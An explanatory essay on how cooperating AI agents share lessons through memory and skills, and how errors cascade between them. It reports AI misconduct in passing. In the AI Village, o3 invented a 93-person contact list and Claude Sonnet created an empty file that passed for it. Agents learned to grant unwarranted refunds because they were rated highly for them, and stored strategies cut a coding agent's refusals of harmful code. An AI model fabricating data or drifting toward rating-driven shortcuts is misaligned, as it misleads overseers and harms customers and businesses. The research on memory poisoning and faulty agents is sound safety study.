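# How cooperating AI agents learn from one another, and how their failures spread

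## What it means for AI agents to learn together and fail together

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it plans a move, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a payments system, and reads the result. Several agents can work together if they can read one another's output or notes. The group can then learn from what happens to any one member, but it can also pick up that member's mistakes.

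Suppose a shop runs ten AI customer-service agents and allows refunds within thirty days of purchase. On Monday, a customer asks for a refund forty days after purchase because the parcel sat in a courier's depot for two weeks, and a human supervisor approves an exception. The agent that handled the case writes a note for the others: "Refunds after thirty days are fine if the customer asks." On Tuesday, all ten agents follow the note and grant late refunds, even to customers who simply changed their minds.

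The ten agents form a multi-agent system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses that term wherever more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Monday's note is a lesson, an entry about what later agents should do or avoid. It is stored in a shared memory, which several agents can write to and read from. On Tuesday, software searched the shared memory for entries resembling each new request and put the note into the agent's context, the text a model uses to produce its next output. This step is called retrieval. If the finance team notices the refund bill on Friday and someone reviews the logs to find out what went wrong and what to change, that review is a post-mortem. The week's events form a cascade, in which a failure in one agent causes failures in others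 that depend on it. The cascade would go a stage further if an accounting agent read the inflated totals and raised next month's refund budget to match.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which an agent appeared to learn a bad rule from its own experience. The researchers simulated a hundred rounds of conversation between customers and a service agent that kept a memory of its past cases, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until it collapsed at round 60. The researchers found in the logs that at some point in the previous ten rounds the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, after which it came to associate refunds with high ratings. The experiment used one agent, simulated customers and a small set of test requests, so it offers some evidence about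 how a bad rule can form but none about how fast the rule would spread through a team.

### Three channels, and how long an error lasts in each

Agents that work on the same task send each other messages. An error in a message stays in the contexts of the agents that received it, and ordinarily disappears when the task ends and those contexts are discarded. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, compares this short-term memory to human working memory. It keeps a single piece of work consistent, and the system then forgets it. If Monday's agent had only told another agent about the refund while working on one case, the damage would probably have stopped at that case.

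A wrong entry in memory that persists between tasks lasts until someone corrects or deletes it, and it can easily remain after the agent that wrote it is gone. Errors can also move from chat into persistent memory more easily than it seems. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025, when several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from different companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. The file remained in the shared system, whereas a chat message would have scrolled out of view, and every agent that later came across it took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

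The third channel is a common underlying model. The shop's ten agents are most likely instances of one model, each with its own context. If that model tends to read exceptions as rules, all ten agents will do so when they meet a case like Monday's, even without a message or memory entry. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in one specification can repeat identically across a whole population of agents, which has no real parallel among human workers. The agents' errors then have a shared cause, but agent seven has not influenced agent three. Influence occurs when a developer trains the model on records of what its agents did, so that one agent's habit ends up in all of them. In either case, cleaning up the shared memory won't remove the error, which lasts until the developer retrains the model or the operator switches to another.

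### Who receives whose output

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, every agent reports to a single hub, which decides what to pass on. In a mesh, every agent sends output to every other. Ten agents have nine links in a chain or a star, and forty-five in a mesh. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes similar patterns as sequential flow (the chain), centralised orchestration (the star) and distributed orchestration (the mesh). It also covers hybrids that combine central direction with some local freedom.

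The refund agents have none of these links and never message each other. Each can still reach the other nine through the shared memory, with a night's delay, so a diagram of the message traffic would miss the only connection that mattered. Real companies may be in a similar position. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built agents to coordinate with each other, with coding tools the main exception. They also found that agents serving different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

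Shared workspaces are much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system in which specialised programs dealt separately with sounds, words and phrases. Each program wrote its partial guesses on a shared data structure called the blackboard, where any other program could build on them or revise them, and a control component chose which program ran next. Engineers came to call designs of this type blackboard systems. They already had the main advantage of a shared memory, since no specialist needs to know which others are working on the problem, and the same weakness, since a wrong entry can mislead any program that uses it. But the guesses on Hearsay-II's blackboard concerned one utterance and had no further use once the system had interpreted it, whereas the refund note can affect how agents treat customers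 who have not called yet.

### The learning loop

Learning through a shared memory has five steps: an agent acts, the system records the outcome, a person or a program works out the cause, an agent writes a lesson, and another agent retrieves it.

Qi and colleagues give a notation for how a single agent works. At step $t$, the agent has an observation $x_t$ and a memory $m_t$, which it uses to retrieve relevant context, $c_t = \phi(x_t, m_t)$. It then reasons, plans, acts and sees a result. Finally, it updates its memory to $m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t)$, where $h_t$ combines what the agent observed, what it did and what resulted. If ten agents share the same memory, $\phi$ can retrieve for the other nine what $\psi$ stored from one agent's experience, so an error in either function can affect all ten.

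Ordinary mistakes happen when the agent acts, such as when it misreads the policy or a tool returns bad data. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents on memories seeded with misleading entries, describes how an agent can come to treat a stray tool result in its memory as historical evidence after retrieving it repeatedly. But the refund agent did nothing wrong at this step, because the supervisor really did approve the exception.

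Recording an outcome requires someone to judge it, often a person with an interest in the result. For example, a customer who has just received a refund may leave five stars. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) traces one kind of drift to agents that save their highly rated runs in long-term memory and later retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. Xie and colleagues measured the effect of slanted ratings using simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and marked down caution. Each answer went back into memory with its rating. Over three rounds, the share of GPT-5's answers showing the risky behaviour rose from 49% to 78% on the benchmark's question-and-answer cases. Without the ratings, it ended at 59%.

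The next step is to find the cause. After a failed run, identifying the agent and the step responsible is called failure attribution. This is hard even in a simple case. On Monday, the parcel was late and the customer asked for a refund, and a single record cannot show which of these led to the refund. When several agents have handled a case, the evidence is also scattered across their separate contexts. Nobody holds a post-mortem after a success, so its cause goes unexamined.

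An agent can diagnose a failure correctly and still introduce an error when it shortens the diagnosis to a line or two. Monday's agent may well have noticed the courier's delay and then left it out of its note. According to Xie and colleagues, contaminated entries in practice seldom look false. They omit a caveat, shift a threshold or draw a slightly too broad conclusion, and the benchmark's list of customer-service risks includes one called "Refund Case Overgeneralization". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between errors that propagate and errors that reproduce. An error propagates when an existing entry affects what an agent does, and it reproduces when that influence carries over into a new entry. Once the refund error has reproduced, deleting Monday's note no longer removes it.

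Agents commonly retrieve notes by similarity of meaning. A request for a refund on day thirty-eight would match the note closely whether or not the parcel was late, because the note doesn't mention a late parcel. What happens next depends largely on how far the agent defers to the note. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. Shao and colleagues tried adding a couple of sentences telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. In scenarios from sales, service, medicine and finance where the stored history favoured a harmful shortcut, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

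By Tuesday evening, ten agents have granted late refunds, their customers are pleased, and the memory has recorded these refunds as successes that support the rule behind them. Xie and colleagues call this pattern consensus bias, in which agents mistake consistency for reliability. If there is a remedy, it starts with provenance, a record of where each entry came from and what agents later built on it. Without that record, agents can mistake ten entries with a single origin for ten independent findings.

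### Changing the text and changing the weights

In the refund story, only the text the model reads changes between Monday and Tuesday. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns one text into another, stay the same.

Putting strategies from past work into an agent's context can be enough to change its behaviour a great deal. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder distil such strategies from its own work over three rounds, then gave it requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In their business scenarios, the models they tested gave no unsafe responses once the memory was removed.

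Contaminated memory does not explain every failure, however. On the question-and-answer cases in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate of misled answers from 27.3% to 67.0%. But on the tasks that involved tools, the two Qwen models they tested with and without memory did about as badly either way, so some of the failures that seem to be learned from memory were already present in the model.

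The alternative is to put experience into the weights through further training, or fine-tuning. Agents then don't have to look the lesson up, but Tang and colleagues judge the results often hard to control and interpret. A person can find the wrong refund note in the shop's memory and delete it, but a set of weights has no equivalent line to find. The two methods also seem to go wrong at different speeds. Shao and colleagues found that safety eroded gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated. The service agent with a memory had gone from steady to broken within ten rounds. A round of corrective safety training then raised one self-trained model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below where it had started.

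### Three positions

One view is that agents should pool experience as widely as possible, so that each can draw on cases the others have met. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing across users helped most when an agent had no relevant experience of its own, though larger pools did not necessarily do better. A rival view is that agents should stay independent, because agents that have not read each other's conclusions are more likely to make different mistakes and to catch one another's. A compromise is to share only what someone has checked, in a store that tracks where each entry came from, whether it is still current and who may read it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds these three controls into a working memory service.

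They differ on four questions. The first is whether errors grow or shrink as they pass between agents. Pooling is much safer if the second agent usually catches the first one's mistake. The second is whether a shared memory gets better or worse with use, as both good and bad entries accumulate. The third is whether a post-mortem can find the real cause of a failure. If it usually can't, checking lessons before release will let through many confident guesses. The fourth is how fast a lesson should spread. A week's delay on the refund note would have helped the shop, but if one of its agents had spotted a new kind of payment fraud on Monday, all ten would have needed to know by Tuesday.

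## The case for pooling experience

Many agents do similar work for different people. An agent that cannot reach what the others have learned has to repeat their trial and error. In an everyday example from *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent automating a data-processing job fails several times because it passes an argument in the wrong format. It eventually finds a version that works but loses it when the session ends, so the next user's agent fails in the same way. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* calls this an "experience-reachability bottleneck" because the knowledge exists, but in another user's history.

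Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*. An agent $i$ working alone can draw only on its own experiences, $M_i$. If $K$ agents share a memory, each can draw on $\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} M_i$, so each should need about $1/K$ as many attempts of its own to reach the same level. They tested this with copies of ExpeL, an agent that extracts rules from its past attempts, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Ten agents with a shared memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions.

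The group therefore learned as much from 500 attempts as one agent did, with each member making only 50 of them. However, the set-up favoured sharing. All ten agents worked through the same fifty questions in different orders, so an agent could often find another agent's successful attempt at the question it was working on. The researchers work for Kioxia, a memory-chip maker that stands to gain if agents store more.

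Pooling should help most with rare events. A type of payment fraud that a single agent meets once a year will turn up almost three times a day somewhere in a fleet of a thousand.

A larger pool can also correct a false impression left by a single case. Yamanaka and colleagues point out that the same action often has different results on different occasions, so an agent that copies its last success or avoids its last failure is mostly responding to chance. In their simulation of a slot machine with three arms, an agent that estimated each arm's average payoff from all its past pulls earned far more than one that stayed with an arm after a win and switched after a loss. In the refund story, Monday's note did so much damage partly because it was the only evidence the other agents had. From a pool of several hundred refund cases, they would probably have learned that supervisors rarely approve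 late refunds, and that the approved ones usually involve a late parcel.

But that only works if the pool contains the cases themselves. Yamanaka and colleagues favour keeping raw records and extracting lessons when a task calls for them, because an agent cannot know in advance what later tasks will require. They gave an agent questions about a company's internal rules and a budget of 100 document look-ups. The budget lasted longer when the agent kept each document whole than when it kept only the passage that answered the current question. They accept that raw records need more storage and slow the agent down, which helps explain why most systems share short lessons instead.

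### From shared sightings to shared lessons

In 1993, Ming Tan compared independent and cooperating learners in a simulated hunt. The hunters moved around a small grid and learned to catch prey by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Tan let them share their current sensations, such as where the prey was; their episodes, the full sequences of what they sensed, did and earned; or their policies, the rules they had learned for choosing actions. Another hunter's sensations helped if the learner could use them efficiently. Hunters that shared episodes or policies learned faster but had to communicate more. When the task required hunters to work together, partners could do much better than independent hunters, though they might start slowly.

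Developers of today's agents choose among similar options. An agent can share with another what it sees now, the record of a past run, or a general rule drawn from many runs.

Later work dealt with the problem that agents behave differently, so that one agent's experience may not suit another. Filippos Christianos, Lukas Schäfer and Stefano Albrecht published a method in 2020 called shared experience actor-critic, in which each agent trains on the others' experience as well as its own. Suppose agent $k$ took action $a$ after observing $o$. When agent $i$ learns from that step, the method multiplies the step's influence by

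$$\frac{\pi_i(a \mid o)}{\pi_k(a \mid o)},$$

the probability that $i$ would have taken the action, divided by the probability that $k$ would. A step that $i$ would almost never take therefore counts for very little. Written lessons have no such discount built in. An agent that reads "refunds after thirty days are fine" has to work out for itself whether the advice suits its own case.

Language models made it possible to share experience in words, without training. In 2023, Reflexion had an agent write a short comment on why an attempt had failed and read it before trying the same task again. Later that year, ExpeL applied the rules it had learned to new tasks and kept successful attempts as examples. In 2024, Memory Sharing pooled question-and-answer pairs from several agents, admitting only those that scored above a threshold. Yamanaka and colleagues object that the scoring applies the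 same criteria to every pair, even though an answer that is useless for one task may be valuable for another.

### How a shared pool works

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* introduced ShareMem in September 2026 as a system for organisations in which each employee has a personal agent. The agents' histories mix procedures that anyone in the company could use, such as a way of structuring a program, with one person's preferences, such as a programmer's naming convention. ShareMem stores the two separately. An experience entry describes how to do a type of task and which preferences to check along the way, while the user's own preference store holds the preferences themselves.

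Suppose an agent books a train for Anna, who always wants an aisle seat. After the booking, a language model acting as memory manager compares the record with up to five similar entries in Anna's own experience store. It can then add, replace or remove an entry, or leave the store unchanged. It is instructed to remove details specific to Anna, so it might write "check the traveller's seat preference before paying", while "aisle" stays among her preferences.

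If the manager changes Anna's store, the change goes to a second manager, which maintains the shared pool. This manager compares the change with nearby shared entries and decides separately what to do, so deleting something from Anna's store does not automatically delete it for everyone. Compared with sending raw sessions straight to the shared pool, which the researchers also tried, doing the local step first took about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to build the memory, and agents scored higher on all three sets of coding tasks.

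When Ben asks his agent to book a train, the system collects up to 25 candidate entries from each relevant collection, some from Ben's own experience and some from the pool. It ranks them together, without reserving places for either source, and gives the agent at most five. Entries from the closest setting come first, so for a task on a website, entries about other sites only fill the places left after those about the same site. Ben's agent also receives up to ten of his own preferences and can search for more as it works. The system fixes whose preferences the agent may search, so it cannot look up Anna's.

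Lessons were much more useful when the agent could search during the task. In coding tests with Alibaba's Qwen model, adding local and shared lessons to a user's preferences raised the score by 9.5 points when the agent could look up further preferences, and by 1.4 points when it could not. A reminder to check the naming convention is of little use to an agent that can't look the convention up. However, the agents that could search also had more turns, which may account for some of the difference.

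### What the pool added

The researchers tested ShareMem with four models on three benchmarks. Mind2Web uses recorded web pages and measures step success, the share of steps at which an agent picks both the right page element and the right action. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 subtasks in delivery, in-store purchases and travel for 56 users with changing preferences. MemoryCode tests whether an agent keeps following a user's coding rules over many sessions. The table gives ShareMem's gain, in percentage points, over the same system without the shared pool.

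| Model | Mind2Web (step success) | VitaBench 2.0 (average success) | MemoryCode (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | +4.10 | +2.16 | +2.91 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | +3.79 | +2.46 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4-26B | +2.46 | +1.34 | +1.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +2.35 | +1.25 | +0.94 |

Every figure is positive, but the gains are modest, averaging about 1.8 points on VitaBench. Access to the user's own preferences helped far more there, raising Qwen's success rate from 7.0% to 26.9%. Adding the shared pool then raised it to 29.1%. Giving Qwen the user's full history, or a rewritten version of it, worked better than ShareMem.

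Letting agents also see other users' preferences, labelled by owner and marked as weak hints, did not help further. Average success on VitaBench was lower than with ShareMem for all four models. On the coding tasks, Gemma's score fell from 57.6 to 50.1, below the 56.9 it reached with its own user's preferences and no lessons. The researchers examined the failed tasks in which an agent had seen other users' preferences. In about 3.4% of them on each benchmark, the agent had broken a requirement by using another user's preference, which its instructions forbade. For Gemma on the coding tasks, the figure was 10.7%.

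The size of the gain depended heavily on how much relevant experience the agent already had. In the main Mind2Web test, one user's history held all the demonstrations for a given website and a different user received the test tasks, so no agent had experience of the site it was tested on. The pool added 4.10 points for Qwen in this test. When the researchers reassigned the same demonstrations so that agents had their own experience of the right website for about half the tasks, the gain fell to 1.30 points. When agents had that experience for 99% of the tasks, the change was −0.13 points. A newly installed agent could therefore benefit a good deal from other agents' memories, while one that has done the same job for months may gain almost nothing.

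A more serious limit is that the Mind2Web lessons came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these with agents' own attempts at the same training tasks, ShareMem's step success fell from 46.6% to 40.7%. The version without a shared pool fell only from 41.9% to 40.4%, so the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. On VitaBench the agents learned from their own work, but the system stored only subtasks that had earned full marks. The evidence for ShareMem therefore mostly supports sharing experience that is already known to be good.

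### Sharing skills between users

Other systems share skills, which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads for suitable tasks. SkillClaw, which Ma and colleagues built at Alibaba, collects complete session records from all users and groups them each night by the skill the agents used. If a skill worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the two records can show where it fails. A language-model agent then rewrites the skill, writes a new one or makes no change. The system tests any new version against the old one before releasing it.

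Much of what SkillClaw learned was practical detail. In one case, agents reading Slack messages had kept using the wrong port number, and the revised skill gave them the right one. On a test query that asked an agent to save a report, the score rose from 28.3% to 100% after one round of revision added details missing from the original skill, such as where the file should go. A query about interpreting deadlines, which depends more on reasoning, gained only 6.9 points. These results support pooling where it seems most likely to help, which is with facts like port numbers that an agent can't work out by reasoning but can easily get from another agent.

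Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days and reported gains of 6.3 to 11.8 points in four categories of task. They compared each day with the skills the agents had on day one, so the figures do not show whether agents learning separately would have improved as much. Some of the gains may not be learning. The entire 8-point rise in the safety category, and 4.6 of the 11.8 points in the search category, came after nights when the system added no new skill and only retested the existing ones. The evidence is clearer in the other two categories, where the whole gain followed the release of a single new or rewritten skill. One set out the steps for summarising messages for executives, and the other told agents to check their input files and folders before starting creative work.

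*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that learn together with agents that learn alone, a comparison SkillClaw lacks. Each agent keeps its session records on the user's machine and sends a server only proposed edits to its skill files, which protects privacy. An agent on the server tracks which tasks each user's agent can do reliably, which it is just learning, which it has a failing skill for, and which it has no skill for. The server agent then edits each agent's skill library separately, rewriting another agent's solution when the original would not suit the recipient's model or software.

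The researchers tested groups of three agents on 20 families of office tasks. When all three used the same model, sharing lessons raised the average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%, a gain of 8.4 points. The average gain was 5.8 points with three different models, and 4.8 points when the agent software also differed. Sharing helped most when the agents were identical, perhaps because an agent can more easily use lessons written by a copy of the same model.

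An agent working alone, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had to plan a factory's capacity from a starting figure of 598.24, which combined overdue orders with new demand. It entered the whole figure as overdue orders and then counted the new demand a second time. The skill it had written for itself included a check of the finished plan but no instructions for splitting the figure. In this family of tasks, the shared library doubled Kimi's success rate from 44.4% to 88.9%, which is the source of the "up to 44.4%" increase in the paper's abstract. Each family has only eight or nine tasks, so the increase amounts to four more tasks solved.

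Sharing also made some results worse. When all three models ran on the same software, Kimi's success rate at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50%, a loss of two tasks. Yang and colleagues take such losses as a sign that a skill that works for one model can mislead another. They also tried giving all three agents one common skill for each family, but individually edited libraries did 9.8 to 12.2 points better on the five families they tested. Pooling therefore seems to work better when agents don't all read the same text.

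It is harder to tell how much of the overall gain came from sharing rather than better editing. The agents that learned alone revised their skills with a single model call after each task. The sharing agents also had the server's agent, which planned its edits and remembered each recipient's past mistakes. A lone agent with an equally good editor might have narrowed the gap.

### Sharing across different systems

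The agents in a pool need not have much in common. Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent KB*, built a knowledge base for agents that run on different software. They filled it with entries distilled from runs on about 7,500 research and question-answering tasks and from some 3,000 programming records, then tested it on other benchmarks. One helper agent searches the knowledge base for a general plan. After the main agent's first attempt, another helper looks for likely mistakes and for past cases where agents dealt with similar ones. The main agent then tries again.

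On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions for general assistants, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 55.2% to 61.2%, correcting 25 wrong answers and introducing 15 new errors. On a set of software repairs, OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23.0% to 31.7%, the largest gain among the five models tested. That gain shrank to 4.3 points when the agents could take twice as many steps.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of the knowledge base, because the baseline agent had only one attempt. When the researchers switched off retrieval but kept the rest of the procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 57.6% on GAIA, so about two-fifths of the improvement did not depend on shared experience. Replacing the distilled entries with raw records gave 58.2%, barely better than no retrieval. This seems to conflict with Yamanaka and colleagues' preference for raw records, although their agent extracted what it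 needed from each document before answering.

Pooling could also let cheap agents benefit from the work of expensive ones. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that run on servers close to their users, and a larger model in the cloud that reads their records and writes lessons. The cloud system gives each intermediate goal a standard label, such as stack(red, blue) for "stack the red block on the blue block", so an agent can find another agent's lesson even if the two phrased the goal differently. Lessons from weak agents must meet a stricter standard to enter the pool than lessons from strong ones. Wang and colleagues report that the weak agents began to complete tasks on which a standard agent with memory had failed entirely, and improved further when stronger agents joined the pool.

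AI companies have versions of this learning loop too. Anthropic's "dreaming" reviews an agent's records between sessions, and Google's Dream-RSI tests new strategies against recorded searches. Both reuse work that agents have already done, which costs less than having them try again. The companies' reported gains remain their own claims until outsiders repeat the tests. Testing against recordings is also limited, because they contain no results for moves that no earlier search made.

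### What failures add

A success shows a complete route to the goal, while a failure shows only that one route didn't work and seldom makes clear where it went wrong. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of pooling, that failures are especially worth sharing because somebody has already suffered the consequences.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a memory of past tasks helps a single agent. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The system writes strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures, each with a title, a one-line description and a short explanation. The judge was right only 72.7% of the time in one test, but results changed little when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised the overall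 success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points for three models.

The researchers isolated the effect of failures by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. It completed 39.0% of them without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Lessons from successes thus accounted for about 70% of the improvement. Adding lessons from failures led to six more completed tasks, on one model and one type of website, which is encouraging but thin support for the idea that failures make valuable lessons.

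Failed runs helped much less in memories designed for successes. Synapse, which stores records of past runs as examples, improved from 40.6% to 41.7% when Ouyang and colleagues added them. Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past runs into reusable procedures, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a procedure drawn from a failed run leads the agent to fail again. A failure seems to be useful only if the system records it as something to avoid.

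Comparing several attempts at the same task appears to yield more than studying each one separately. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent try each shopping task five times and counted the best result. The agent completed 52.4% of the tasks when the system drew lessons from each attempt separately, and 55.1% when it compared the attempts before writing anything down. If one attempt fails and another succeeds, their differences are the obvious places to look for the cause.

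The best argument for pooling failures is probably that a single agent rarely has both a failed and a successful run at the same task unless it deliberately repeats its work, whereas a thousand agents with similar jobs produce such pairs all the time. SkillClaw uses these pairs when it compares users of the same skill. It keeps what the successful sessions have in common and changes what went wrong in the others. However, SkillClaw, FederatedSkill and Agent KB all learn from failed and successful runs together, so their overall gains do not show how much an agent benefits from another agent's failures.

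## The case for keeping agents independent

The experiments on pooling mostly measured what agents gain when the others do their work well. But agents also crash, stall and hand over bad work, and these problems can spread between linked agents. For this reason, engineers who run large computer services have long favoured loose coupling, a design in which each part depends as little as possible on the rest. Independence also has a statistical advantage, because five opinions are worth more than one only if they don't all go wrong on the same questions.

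### Agents that wait for one another

Suppose the shop divides each refund into ten steps and gives each step to a different agent. One reads the request, another finds the order, another checks the delivery date, and so on. If each agent gets its step right 95% of the time and nobody corrects a mistake further down the line, the refund comes out right only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time. To bring that back up to 95%, each agent would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. In general, $m$ steps in series with independent error rates $p_i$ all succeed with probability

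$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i).$$

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that a job of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time, even if each step is 99% reliable. The same calculation applies to a single agent that takes all the steps itself, but splitting the job among agents adds handoffs, which can also fail.

Agents that work side by side have the same problem if something has to wait for all of them. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) state the general point with a slogan from their work at Google: "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies." If each of ten agents finishes on time 95% of the time, a coordinator that needs all ten results will be on time in only 60% of cases. Patel and colleagues report that running five copies of an agent in parallel took about 47% longer than running one, because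 the system had to wait for the slowest.

A slow or failed part can also make the others fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers resend those a second later on top of the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash and push its load onto its neighbours. Reducing the traffic slightly doesn't stop the failures. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, a service built for 10,000 requests a second may recover only when demand falls to about 1,000.

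Retries are worse when they happen at several levels, because the attempts multiply. Suppose a refund agent asks a records agent, which asks a search agent, which queries a database, and each of the three agents tries four times before giving up. One refund request can then reach the database $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ times, just when it is least able to handle the load. Language-model agents may make this harder to control, because an agent that receives an error can rephrase its request or look for another route to the same data. A simple limit on repeated calls would probably miss both.

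Engineers use timeouts to make a caller stop waiting after a fixed period, so that it doesn't stall along with the service it called. Google also recommends limiting retries, for example to sixty a minute for each process, and using random, lengthening pauses between attempts so that callers don't all retry at once. The IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* suggests letting only one or two layers retry and capping retries as a share of traffic. With a cap of 2%, a service that makes 5,000 calls a second adds at most 100 retries a second during an outage.

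Michael Nygard's 2007 book *Release It!* popularised two further devices. A circuit breaker counts recent failures and, once there are too many, refuses further calls immediately instead of letting each one wait and fail. After a pause it lets a trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds. Separate resource pools, which Nygard called bulkheads after the watertight walls in a ship, give each dependency its own share of workers or connections. If the courier's tracking service hangs, the agents waiting for it can use up only the connections set aside for tracking, so the shop can still take payments.

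These devices work well against agents that stop or slow down, because a missing answer is easy to notice. They work less well against wrong answers, which are usually harder to spot. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages in 15,882 runs of small agent teams. When a message handing over finished evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every failure with complete records gave an immediate sign. When the message arrived with part of its content missing, the receiving agent could still read it and carried on, so 76.2% of the failures gave no immediate sign that could trip a circuit breaker.

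### Agents that are wrong together

Asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer is an obvious protection against wrong answers. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics for juries in 1785. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them will be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 94\%.$$

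If the five always err together, voting adds nothing and the majority is right 80% of the time. In an intermediate case, the five are either all right or all wrong on half of the questions, and err independently on the other half. The majority is then right $0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 94\% \approx 87\%$ of the time, so half the benefit of voting is lost.

Adding agents helps less when they share errors. If their errors were independent, a large enough group would almost always be right. But if the agents all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, no group can be right more than 90% of the time, because on the first half it is wrong as often as a single agent, which is a fifth of the time.

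Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent-software company Lyzr, use the same model of partly shared errors. If each agent errs with probability $p$ and a fraction $\rho$ of cases are shared, the vote errs at a rate of

$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p,$$

where $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of a vote among independent agents. In this model $\rho$ is also the correlation between two agents' errors. They report a correlation of 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when they varied its temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and about 0.08 across models from different families.

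Putting their numbers into the formula shows how much a small correlation raises the error rate. If five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.1% of the time. That rate rises to about 0.5% at a correlation of 0.08, 1.0% at 0.18, and 2.2% at 0.42. Using different models is therefore well worth doing, but the majority will still be wrong more than four times as often as with independent agents.

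The paper's main claim fails the same check. Patel and colleagues say that votes of up to thirteen agents reduced errors to 3.4 per million. But by their own formula, a correlation of 0.08 leaves an error rate of at least 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, however many agents vote. They also say the method can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this figure comes from an algebra mistake, and the correct limit for thirteen agents is roughly 0.00005. They acknowledge that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required knowledge that none of the agents had.

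Independent measurements suggest that correlations between different models may be higher than 0.08. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the best model from each supplier may therefore provide less diversity than a buyer hopes for.

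Model monoculture means that many agents run on the same model or on closely related ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. It treats this separately from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging for themselves. The two problems need different remedies, because stopping agents from reading each other's answers prevents conformity but doesn't fix a flaw in the model they share.

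Keeping agents independent conflicts with pooling their lessons. In the FederatedSkill tests, agents gained most from each other's lessons when they all ran on the same model, but such agents are also the most likely to share a blind spot that no vote among them would reveal.

### What happens when one agent fails

Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in an early experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. Average performance on coding, arithmetic, translation and text-evaluation tasks fell by 23.7% in systems arranged as a line, 10.5% in flat systems where agents talked back and forth, and 5.5%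 in hierarchical ones.

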